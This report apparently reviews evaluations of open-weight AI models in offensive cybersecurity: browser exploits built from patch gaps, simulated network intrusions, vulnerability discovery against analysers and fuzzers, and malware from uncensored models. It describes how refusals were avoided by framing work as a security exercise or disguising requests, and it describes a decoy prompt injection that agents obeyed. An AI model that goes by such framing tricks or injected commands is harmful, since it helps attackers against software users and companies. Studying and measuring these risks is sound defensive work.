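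In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a patched memory flaw to read and change memory inside the browser, but those protections still kept it from reaching the file, so it had to add several more stages. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, so they weren't purely attacks on known flaws. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill with its own tests. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, and they expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder.

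Several of the attacks shared that second flaw, so the six releases were not independent tests. Six successes in six independent tests would suggest a success rate of at least 60 percent against similar releases, but these six are closer to two or three tests. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works now that Mozilla has removed the flaw.

The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed to exploit it. This fits the ExploitBench results, where the model could take over just V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in about one attempt in six when given the flaw and its fix. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open model might still succeed, and point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then due for release within days.

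They also expect programs with private code to become vulnerable in this way. An attacker can compare the finished program before and after an update. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model could do this with Windows, but Epoch AI did not test whether open models could. For open-source projects, Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but a week is still several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed.

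### Who could have set this up?

The figure of $1,000 per release leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. It spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target's environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least about $16,700 each. An attacker wouldn't have to repeat all of this work, since some of it served only to keep the experiment fair, such as withholding information from after each release. But a hacker with limited resources probably couldn't spend $100,000 to find out whether the method worked.

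Besides money, the attack required someone who understood software security, or at least a good programmer with patience. Someone had to know that the patch gap exists and is worth attacking, give the agent the right version of the browser to test against, and confirm that the stolen file had really come through the browser's defences. The experiment shows that the model can write the exploit once competent people have done the preparation. It included no novices, so it doesn't show that an unsophisticated hacker could have done that preparation.

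ExploitBench provides even more of the setup. Its agents start with five ready-made builds of the flawed V8, the usual debugging tools, and a grader that reports which stage they have reached. An attacker working on a new flaw would have to assemble most of that and would get less feedback. The remaining work can also easily go wrong. In the Japanese institute's first run, three unsuitable settings made the strongest open model of the time look incapable, and a beginner might well have moved on to something else.

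How long this protection lasts depends on how the set-up spreads. Lee and Brumley have published theirs, and a single command now starts a coding agent on any of the 41 flaws. If a skilled group built and sold a similar package for attacking current browsers, the buyer would need far less expertise and would pay closer to $1,000 than to $100,000. Some buyers might pay even less, because attackers have already run open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts, as 日本時事新聞 notes. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on commercial services, presenting the work as a security exercise, and no provider refused or intervened.

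## Can open models carry an attack through a whole network?

A browser exploit like the one GLM-5.3 wrote for Firefox is one step in an intrusion. To reach the freight company's contracts, an intruder must complete many steps in the right order and remember what each one revealed. In July 2026, Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network in one run out of ten. By December, its successor could sometimes get through a small network with antivirus software, about as often as a leading closed model from June.

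### Why long attacks fail

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 90 percent reliability and 32 steps, that is 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3 percent. The average number of steps it completes is

$$\text{average steps} = \frac{p(1-p^n)}{1-p}$$

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Chance of finishing |
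|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 92% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An evaluator who tested single steps would see little difference between a model that succeeds 96 percent of the time and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the second would finish the whole attack almost three times as often.

In practice, a failed step doesn't necessarily end the attack. If the agent notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and its chance of finishing rises from 3 to 72 percent. A second try doesn't help an agent that lacks the necessary skill or wrongly believes the first try worked. A second try may also be impossible, for example if the first locked the account the agent needed.

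### Two tests from 2024

Meta's early test of Llama 3 as an agent targeted one machine. Wan and colleagues had the model run commands from a Kali Linux computer against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, in a simulated ransomware attack with four phases. Over 85 runs, the model was good at finding out which services the server was running, and it sometimes identified a vulnerability. Every attempt to exploit one failed, so the model never gained any access to maintain or extend. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low, but acknowledged that a more elaborate agent program might do better.

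Heckel (2024), in the Cambridge master's thesis *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, criticised a more basic feature of Meta's program, which did not let the model hold a continuing session with an interactive tool such as Metasploit. The model had to specify the whole attack in a single command, with every setting correct, and could learn little from an error.

Heckel built an agent that kept the session open and could wait for slow commands to finish. It had three attempts at each of nine easy machines from Hack The Box.

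| Model | Weights | Attempts that gained access | Attempts that read the administrator's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 15 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3 405B | Open | 8 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Heckel's conclusion that the newest downloadable models were on par with a leading closed one is fair for Mistral Large 2, but Llama 3 gained access only about half as often as GPT-4o. Llama 3 still succeeded in eight of 27 attempts, after failing in all 85 of Meta's runs, so Meta's program had probably limited its performance. Heckel's targets may also have been easier, since most had known flaws that Metasploit or similar tools could exploit. On the three machines that required more interaction, the models gained access only once.

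Heckel also tested a defence that works only against AI. A decoy machine displayed text telling any agent that scanned it to run a command chosen by the defender. All three models ran the command in all three attempts. When Heckel warned them about such tricks in advance, GPT-4o stopped running it, but the two open models still ran it every time.

### "The Last Ones"

Both 2024 tests used single machines, so the agents never had to move through a network. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", an agent has to move through a network of roughly 20 machines on four subnets (separate parts of the network) to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its 32 steps form nine milestones and include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering.

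A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent program condenses earlier parts of the record. If this leaves out a password or a machine's purpose, an attack that was going well can stall.

GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in AISI's ten runs. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, did not get as far on the range as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model. A full run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either version of Opus.

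Kimi K3 did better. UK AISI and CAISI found that it averaged 17 steps and finished one in ten runs. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests had finished six and seven out of ten runs. The Decoder reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range.

One success in ten runs shows that an open model can complete such an attack without human help, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. But the designers of the test range built in a route for the attack, and a real network might have no route that the model could use.

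### Scenarios based on real intrusions

*CyScenarioBench* describes a different set of simulated attacks that the security firm Irregular uses. Irregular's researchers study real incidents, identify the decisions the attackers faced, and build new networks that pose similar ones. The networks can include monitoring tools that react to an attack and simulated employees, some easier to fool than others. In some scenarios, the agent has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so models can't have learned the solutions from published material.

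At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of them. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, but GLM-5.2 still solved none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to build on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first verified solution by an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, although it uses only 104 billion of them at a time.

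GLM-5.3 then solved three of the 13 scenarios at least once each (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The cheating in the title refers to other tests. In those three scenarios, the model used a compromised application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

### Networks with basic defences

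AISI later built three ranges with stronger defences. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on these ranges. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November. Mythos 5 dates from June and was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by December. The detailed results in the table come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

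| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled, signed network traffic | Finished 3 of 10 runs, averaging step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10 runs, averaging step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Agent starts outside with no credentials; patched machines, accounts with reduced privileges | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none of 10 runs, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
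| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known way in after a security review | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

In Doing Life, the agent starts inside the network. In the advanced version, its way in is a vulnerable website that the designers deliberately exposed. AISI gave both models the same tools. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused nothing.

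With so few runs, one model could be considerably better than the other without the results showing it. The models' similar average progress makes a very large difference in Doing Life less likely, but AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

Faisal puts the cost of a successful Kimi run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would spend about $140 per success, and one who succeeded once in ten would spend about $420. Failed runs could well cost more, because each can use up to 200 million tokens.

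These costs are also for attacks that nobody interrupts. The antivirus software can block a harmful program, but like AISI's earlier ranges, these three networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. They are also entirely on the company's premises, so the results don't show how well the models would attack the cloud services that many companies use.

### Missing skill or losing track?

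Irregular attributes GLM-5.2's failures mainly to trouble sustaining a long attack. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as technically skilled as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those closed models did better on the long scenarios. Irregular sees a similar gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models, although K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack and recovering from mistakes.

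AISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range "The Last Ones". But the range might require a particular skill that the short tasks don't test, and AISI's records of stalled runs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In the Doing Life results, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an average of 20 of the 23 steps and finished three runs in ten. With the same average, a model that was equally reliable at every step would have finished about three runs in four. The seven unfinished runs must have reached about step 19 on average, so failures tended to come late in the attack. One or more late steps may have been too difficult, or the model may have become less reliable as the record grew longer.

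To separate these explanations, evaluators could restart a stalled agent at the step where it failed, with a clean record and everything it needed from the earlier steps. If it then succeeded, it had probably lost track; otherwise, it probably lacked the skill. Meta's Code World Model test came close to this by providing corrections after each failed step. The four open models still failed around half of the steps, which suggests that lack of skill was a serious problem for them, at least with the tools Meta provided.

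On ranges with a planted route, comparisons with closed models make losing track the more likely reason for much of the newer models' remaining gap. Zero Energy is different because an agent has to find a route that the security reviewers missed, and good notes alone won't reveal one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models got through in every completed run, so the network could be broken into, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 probably lacked some of the skill it required.

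## Do open models find software flaws better than existing tools?

Free tools for finding unknown software flaws existed long before language models, so an open-weight model helps an attacker only if it finds flaws those tools miss without producing more false alarms than anyone can check. On short pieces of code, open models have found more flaws than common analysis tools since early 2025, though with many false alarms. They are much less reliable on whole programs, where the best systems combine models with the older tools.

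### Three ways to look for a flaw

A static analyser examines source code without running it, using rules that describe known kinds of mistakes. One rule might trace text typed into a web form and warn if it reaches a database command unchecked. Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL both work this way. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* that such tools usually catch only the patterns someone has written a rule for.

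A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Developers often add sanitizers, checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. The input that causes a crash is proof of the flaw. But fuzzers can miss flaws in code that generated inputs rarely reach, and they won't detect that a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, because nothing crashes.

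A language model processes code as text, including the names and comments that explain its purpose. It doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of mistake, so it can sometimes find mistakes that nobody anticipated. It can also report flaws that don't exist, give a different answer on the next run, and fail to follow a program too large to process at once.

### How many of the warnings are real?

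Three measures describe a tool's performance. Precision is the share of its warnings that are real, recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean code that it flags:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

*TP* is the number of real flaws found, *FP* the number of false alarms, *FN* the number of flaws missed, and *TN* the number of clean pieces of code not flagged.

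Suppose a program has 1,000 functions (small units of code), of which ten contain a flaw. A tool with 80 percent recall finds eight of them. If its false-positive rate is 10 percent, it also flags 99 of the 990 clean functions, so only 8 of its 107 warnings are correct, a precision of about 7 percent. An auditor who takes half an hour to check each warning would need more than 53 hours to confirm the eight flaws.

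| False-positive rate | Real flaws found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |

An attacker may need only one flaw and so can tolerate low recall, but still has to find a real flaw among the false alarms. Many studies combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is high only if both are high.

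### Models and analysers on short programs

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with 13 static analysers and two formal verification tools, which try to prove properties of code mathematically. Security experts wrote 250 C programs for the test, averaging 42 lines, of which 150 contained one flaw and 100 had none. The CASTLE score rewards finding flaws, with a bonus for common and dangerous types, and subtracts a point for each false alarm. A perfect tool would get 1,250 points, and one that never raised a warning would get 200.

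| Tool | Precision | Recall | Clean programs flagged, out of 100 | CASTLE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (closed model) | 63% | 78% | 40 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open model) | 47% | 90% | 59 | 956 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (open model) | 34% | 70% | 69 | 708 |
| ESBMC (formal verification) | 62% | 35% | 9 | 661 |
| CodeQL (static analyser) | 48% | 29% | 21 | 634 |
| Semgrep (static analyser) | 34% | 23% | 27 | 541 |
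| Gemma 2 9B (open model) | 20% | 40% | 58 | 436 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open model) | 20% | 51% | 78 | 417 |

DeepSeek R1 was as precise as CodeQL and found three times the share of flaws. The small open models did worse than both analysers in the table. But most of the test programs contained a flaw, unlike ordinary code. If both tools' rates held for the 1,000 functions above, R1 would find nine of the ten flaws and flag 584 clean functions, while CodeQL would find three flaws and flag 208 clean functions. Neither list would be much use to an auditor. The clean test programs may look more suspicious than ordinary code, so the false alarm rates in practice could well be lower.

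The instructions to the models also encouraged guessing. The models were told they would gain five points for each flaw they found and lose one for each false alarm, so reporting a suspected flaw raised their expected score whenever it had more than a one in six chance of being real.

Gnieciak and Szandala found a similar advantage on ten small C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V3 had an F1 score of 0.750 and GPT-4.1 had 0.797, compared with 0.546 for the best of three analysers and 0.386 for CodeQL. DeepSeek had the highest false-positive ratio of the three models tested. Each project was at most 5,500 characters long, so it fit in a single prompt.

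Larger programs are harder for the models to check. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged clean examples into a program of more than 400 lines, the models tended to report flaws that weren't there. Most models also failed to reliably find a single real flaw hidden in the program.

An analyser's results also depend on its rules. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free version of Semgrep found none of four known flaws in WordPress plugins, while language models found three. The researchers acknowledge that better rules might have closed the gap. Analysers did better on AI-written code in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which measured recall at 54 percent for Semgrep and 34 percent for CodeQL.

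### High scores on bad data

Researchers had reported impressive results for code models before 2025, but much of the underlying data was poor. To collect vulnerable functions with little effort, they took code changes that fixed a security flaw and labelled every function in each change as vulnerable. Programmers often tidy up neighbouring code in the same change, so many of those functions had never been vulnerable.

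Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, report that only 25 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset, were actually vulnerable. Of the vulnerable functions in its test set, 12.7 percent were exact copies of functions in the training data, so a model could get them right by memorizing them. In CVEFixes, another dataset, 18.9 percent were copies.

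Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. They removed duplicate functions, labelled functions more strictly, and tested models only on code newer than their training code. StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26 percent when trained and tested on BigVul. That same model scored 3.09 percent when tested on PrimeVul.

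Bad data explains only part of the drop. Flaws are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers the F1 score even for an equally good detector. The model had also been trained on BigVul's wrong labels. Training it on PrimeVul raised the score to 18.05 percent, which reflects its ability more fairly but is still low. With the false-positive rate limited to 0.5 percent, it missed almost 90 percent of the flaws. In the example with 1,000 functions, it would find one flaw and raise about five false alarms.

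Its accuracy, the share of all functions it classified correctly, was 97.02 percent. A program that called every function safe would have scored higher, at 97.3 percent.

Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its corrected version, which often differ by only a line or two. StarCoder2 classified both functions correctly in 2.3 percent of pairs and called both safe in 88.3 percent. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25 percent of the pairs right. GPT-4, a much larger closed model, did no better than random guessing even when prompted to reason step by step.

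These results are a good reason to distrust the earlier scores, but they don't show how well current models find flaws. StarCoder2 had to label each function without seeing the surrounding code, whereas a modern agent can open other files, run the program and test whether a suspected flaw is real.

### Finding a flaw by triggering it

Running a program removes much of the doubt about whether a flaw in it is real. Meta used a simple form of this test in *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), giving models tiny programs and asking for an input that would make each one misbehave. The tasks include meeting several conditions on a piece of text, manipulating a database query and overwriting a program's memory. Software generates many of the tasks anew, so a model can't just remember the answers.

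Llama 3 405B scored 22 percent higher than GPT-4 Turbo on these tests. Wan and colleagues still wrote that there was no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools and manual methods on real programs. They thought models reasoned poorly about code, couldn't handle programs as large as real ones, and needed feedback from other tools. They didn't run a fuzzer or an analyser on the same tests, so this was a judgement about the state of the field, though a reasonable one in July 2024.

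*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real software, using 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The typical project has about 387,000 lines of code. In the main task, an agent gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the corrected one, which shows that it has triggered the right flaw.

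GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best result, solving 22.0 percent of a subset of 300 tasks. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 led on the full set with 17.9 percent. The open models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B ranked below GPT-4.1, which solved about 9 percent. Three models specialised in software engineering solved at most 2 percent each, although they did well on a test of ordinary programming. In August 2026, Z.ai reported a far higher score of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3.

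That score is less impressive when compared with existing tools, because OSS-Fuzz had already found every flaw in CyberGym. A model that solved all 1,507 tasks would only match the fuzzer, and it would have had a description of each flaw to guide it. When Wang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4.1's success rate fell to 3.5 percent. This figure slightly understates the model's ability to find flaws, since it got no credit for finding one other than the target flaw.

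Wang and colleagues also ran agents on 431 projects covered by OSS-Fuzz to look for flaws the fuzzers had missed. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that GPT-5 also found. Agents attempting the main task found nine more by accident when they triggered the wrong flaw. Those nine had existed for an average of at least 969 days. So by 2025, models could find flaws that fuzzers had missed, but the two that did so in the 431-project search were closed.

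DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, encouraged closer use of language models with existing tools in its AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that found and fixed flaws in open-source software without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, all seven finalists ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six used a language model to write starting inputs for them. Some also used CodeQL or Semgrep to suggest where to look. The fourth-placed team reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and fixed 14 (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, 2025).

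The finalists had to publish their systems' code, but the language models those systems used were not necessarily open. *ATLANTIS* (2025), from another finalist, explains that the organisers blocked internet access during the rounds except to approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the systems. A team might still have run an open model on its own machines, but the competition did not test how well an open model would have performed in place of a commercial one.

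### Forescout's tests, a year apart

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested open models alongside commercial models and "underground" ones advertised to criminals. Each model had to find flaws in two short programs and then help write exploits for two others. None of the 16 open models gave a fully correct answer to any task. Most of the 17 commercial models found the first flaw.

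Forescout's grouping makes open models look worse than they were. It used the online versions of DeepSeek R1 and V3 and counted them as commercial, although their weights are public. R1 found both flaws, and V3 was one of only three models to produce a working exploit for the harder target. The 16 models in the open group were small or heavily compressed, and several had their safety restrictions removed. The results show the limits of what people could easily run on their own hardware, but not of open-weight models in general.

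The results for the underground models are also hard to interpret. Forescout could test only 11 of the 23 models it collected, and at least five of those were front ends to commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The company didn't count false alarms, so a model that reported ten imaginary flaws and the real one could pass.

In 2026, Forescout repeated the test with agents. This time all five open models found both flaws, but only two models also completed both exploits, the open Kimi K2.5 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Forescout then gave the agents the harder task of finding a serious exploitable flaw in an older version of OpenNDS, the software behind the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. DeepSeek v3.2 succeeded in one of five runs. The other four open models reported false flaws in all 20 of their runs. The three closed models succeeded in four of their 15 runs, and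 three of those successes came from Opus 4.6.

Opus also found a new flaw that Forescout's experts had missed. CodeQL and Semgrep could not have found it, because it depended on data passing between two programming languages. Forescout also used a set of Claude agents to sort 72 alerts from the analysers. The agents rejected 66 as false, and running the software ruled out four more. The remaining two alerts, both from CodeQL, led to two other new vulnerabilities. A model can therefore be useful for sorting an analyser's warnings as well as for finding flaws itself.

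### Small open models and the flaws Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort asked whether finding them required such a powerful model. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a vulnerability-finding system that can use various models, so the company benefits if the answer is no.

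Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open, a function from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw. All eight found the flaw, including the smaller gpt-oss, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD was much harder for the models. The larger gpt-oss explained it fully, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

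After a reader's complaint, Fort also tested the corrected FreeBSD function. Six models had three attempts each, and in 12 of the 18 attempts they wrongly said the code was still vulnerable. Only the larger gpt-oss was right every time. If a model calls the code vulnerable both before and after the fix, its success on the original is much weaker evidence that it can find flaws.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection, that Fort's models were told where to look and given hints about what to look for, while Mythos Preview had to search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving models either the whole file or only the function that contained the flaw, with eight attempts each.

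For the FreeBSD flaw, Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open, identified the flawed function in seven of eight attempts when shown only that function. Given the whole file, it identified the function once, after first naming something else. DeepSeek R1 never found it in the whole file. The closed models also struggled with the whole file. GPT-5.4 fell from eight correct attempts to two, and Opus 4.6 usually identified the right function only after an incorrect first answer. Even the whole-file test is easier than searching an operating system, which has thousands of files.

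AISLE replied with *System Over Model*, reporting that a simple program using small models could scan an entire codebase without being told where to look. The program found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of the objection, since small models can evidently search if a program divides the code up for them. But the program's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms someone had to reject. The same is true in SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, where an open Qwen model on a laptop produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 but could have made many more mistakes.

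Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms examined 1,900 of the 23,019 suspected flaws Mythos Preview found and confirmed 90.8 percent of those. The other 21,119 findings could be less reliable. No open model's findings appear to have been reviewed on this scale.

### The position in late 2026

Semgrep compared newer models in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026). The comparison used four codebases in which people had reviewed 275 suspected access-control flaws and confirmed 144. These flaws let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. A fuzzer that detects crashes would miss them, and a static analyser has trouble finding them because the code often doesn't show who should have access.

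| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Mythos | Closed | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 88.9% | 6.7% |

Most of the open models' warnings were correct, a great improvement on 2025, when false alarms were common, but even Kimi K3 missed three quarters of the flaws. The low figure for Mythos is hard to compare with the others because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product and graded its answers differently. GLM-5.3 was worse than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, although it was far better at writing exploits for known ones.

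The program around the model had a larger effect than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three such programs. Semgrep sells one of them, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Forescout's results and the AI Cyber Challenge also support it.

Open models are now useful to attackers alongside analysers and fuzzers, but are poor replacements for them. An analyser can flag places to look, the model can sort these and look for mistakes that no rule covers, and running the program can confirm the result. Running the program also lets a computer rule out many false alarms that would otherwise take an expert hours to check, at least for flaws with a visible effect. GLM-5.3's use of an unpublished Firefox flaw shows what this approach can achieve.

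## Does malware written by uncensored open models work?

An intruder who has reached the clerk's computer at the freight company still needs malware to keep access or steal files. An "uncensored" model, one with its safeguards removed, will usually write some on request. But the code may not run, may not do what the intruder wanted, or may set off the antivirus software. Most researchers have measured only whether models answer such requests. The few who ran the code found that small open models can write simple harmful programs, and do so reliably if something checks the results. No one appears to have published a test of complete malware written by one of the strongest open models.

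### From an answer to a working program

Suppose someone sends a model 100 requests for malware and it answers 95. Of the resulting programs, 60 compile, meaning that they can be translated into a form a computer can run, and 25 do what the request asked on an isolated test machine. If antivirus software catches 15 of those 25, the other ten work and go undetected.

The model complied with 95 percent of the requests, nearly four times the share it answered with a working program. Ranking models by compliance can also put them in the wrong order, because a model that refuses half the requests but writes 30 working programs for the rest would be more useful to an attacker than this one.

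A low rate of working code offers little protection if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 25 percent chance of working, ten attempts have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one working program. But the attacker must still identify a working one, and a beginner might not be able to.

### Benchmarks that stop at the answer

*RMCBench* (2024) sent 473 requests for malicious code to 11 models, which refused 29 percent of them on average. They refused 40 percent of requests that described a program in words, but only 12 percent of those that asked them to complete or translate existing malicious code. MalwareBench, from *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), also disguises its requests to get past refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused 61 percent of the disguised requests and o1-preview refused 77 percent, but neither benchmark's refusal rates measure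 whether the code works.

They are also hard to compare with one another. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 such sets, each containing from 100 to 12,662 requests. None came with a standard measure of how well judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Some sets mix requests for code with questions about malware, and models treat the two differently. In unpublished tests by Young and Moody, 13 coding models refused nearly all the questions, but their refusal rates for matching code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower.

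For a safety-stripped model, a refusal benchmark mostly confirms that the stripping worked.

### What criminals were selling in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested nine AI services advertised to criminals. The researchers took 21 requests for malicious code from the sellers' own advertisements and sent each request to every service three times. They checked whether each reply contained code, whether the code compiled, and whether VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, flagged it.

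Lin and colleagues call several of the underlying models "uncensored", but these include OpenAI's older Davinci models, which were closed. Only FreedomGPT ran on a model that anyone could download, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The researchers also tested that model directly, along with Pygmalion-13B, another open model that criminals had used.

| Service or model | Underlying model | Replied with code | Code compiled | Compiled and passed VirusTotal |
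|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (closed) | 78% | 67% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (closed) | 100% | 65% | 63% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open) | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, tested directly | – | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Pygmalion-13B, tested directly | – | 66% | 47% | 47% |

Luna answered every request, but only about one in six of its replies compiled. Pygmalion answered a third fewer requests but produced almost three times as much code that compiled.

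Code that compiles may still be useless. Two security professionals reviewed 30 programs that had compiled and passed VirusTotal. Four were harmless and did things like process text, while the other 26 were meant for attacks such as stealing browser cookies or deleting files. The services also wrote 50 exploits for two known flaws in a call-centre program, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Many of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

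Both open models trailed the four best services, which all ran on closed models and wrote code that compiled 52 to 67 percent of the time. But open models such as Luna had the advantage for criminals that nobody could retire them. Three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024.

### Running the code

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran the programs that models wrote in response to 182 requests from RMCBench. Each model worked in an agent that could write files, run them and correct its own mistakes. The models still had their refusal training. In the table, each column counts only programs that passed the previous stage, as a share of all requests.

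| Model | Weights | Complied | Code judged harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 78% | 78% | 75% | 42% |
| Mistral Large | Open | 77% | 74% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 51% | 49% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 74% | 70% | 61% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 33% | 32% | 31% | 19% |
| o1 | Closed | 24% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

Llama complied far more often than Qwen3 but produced fewer programs that ran. Results also varied by type of malware. For adware, which shows unwanted advertisements, 61 percent of requests led to harmful code and 56 percent to code that ran. For rootkits, which hide an intruder deep in the operating system, the figures were 64 and 27 percent.

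"Ran" here means that the program finished without an error. A program that does nothing useful can therefore pass, while a working keylogger might fail because it is supposed to keep running. *CodeMimicry* (2026) used a similar criterion and found that 97 percent of the malicious code samples obtained from eight models ran. That figure excludes requests that produced no code, so it isn't comparable with the table, but it suggests that code failing to run is becoming less of an obstacle.

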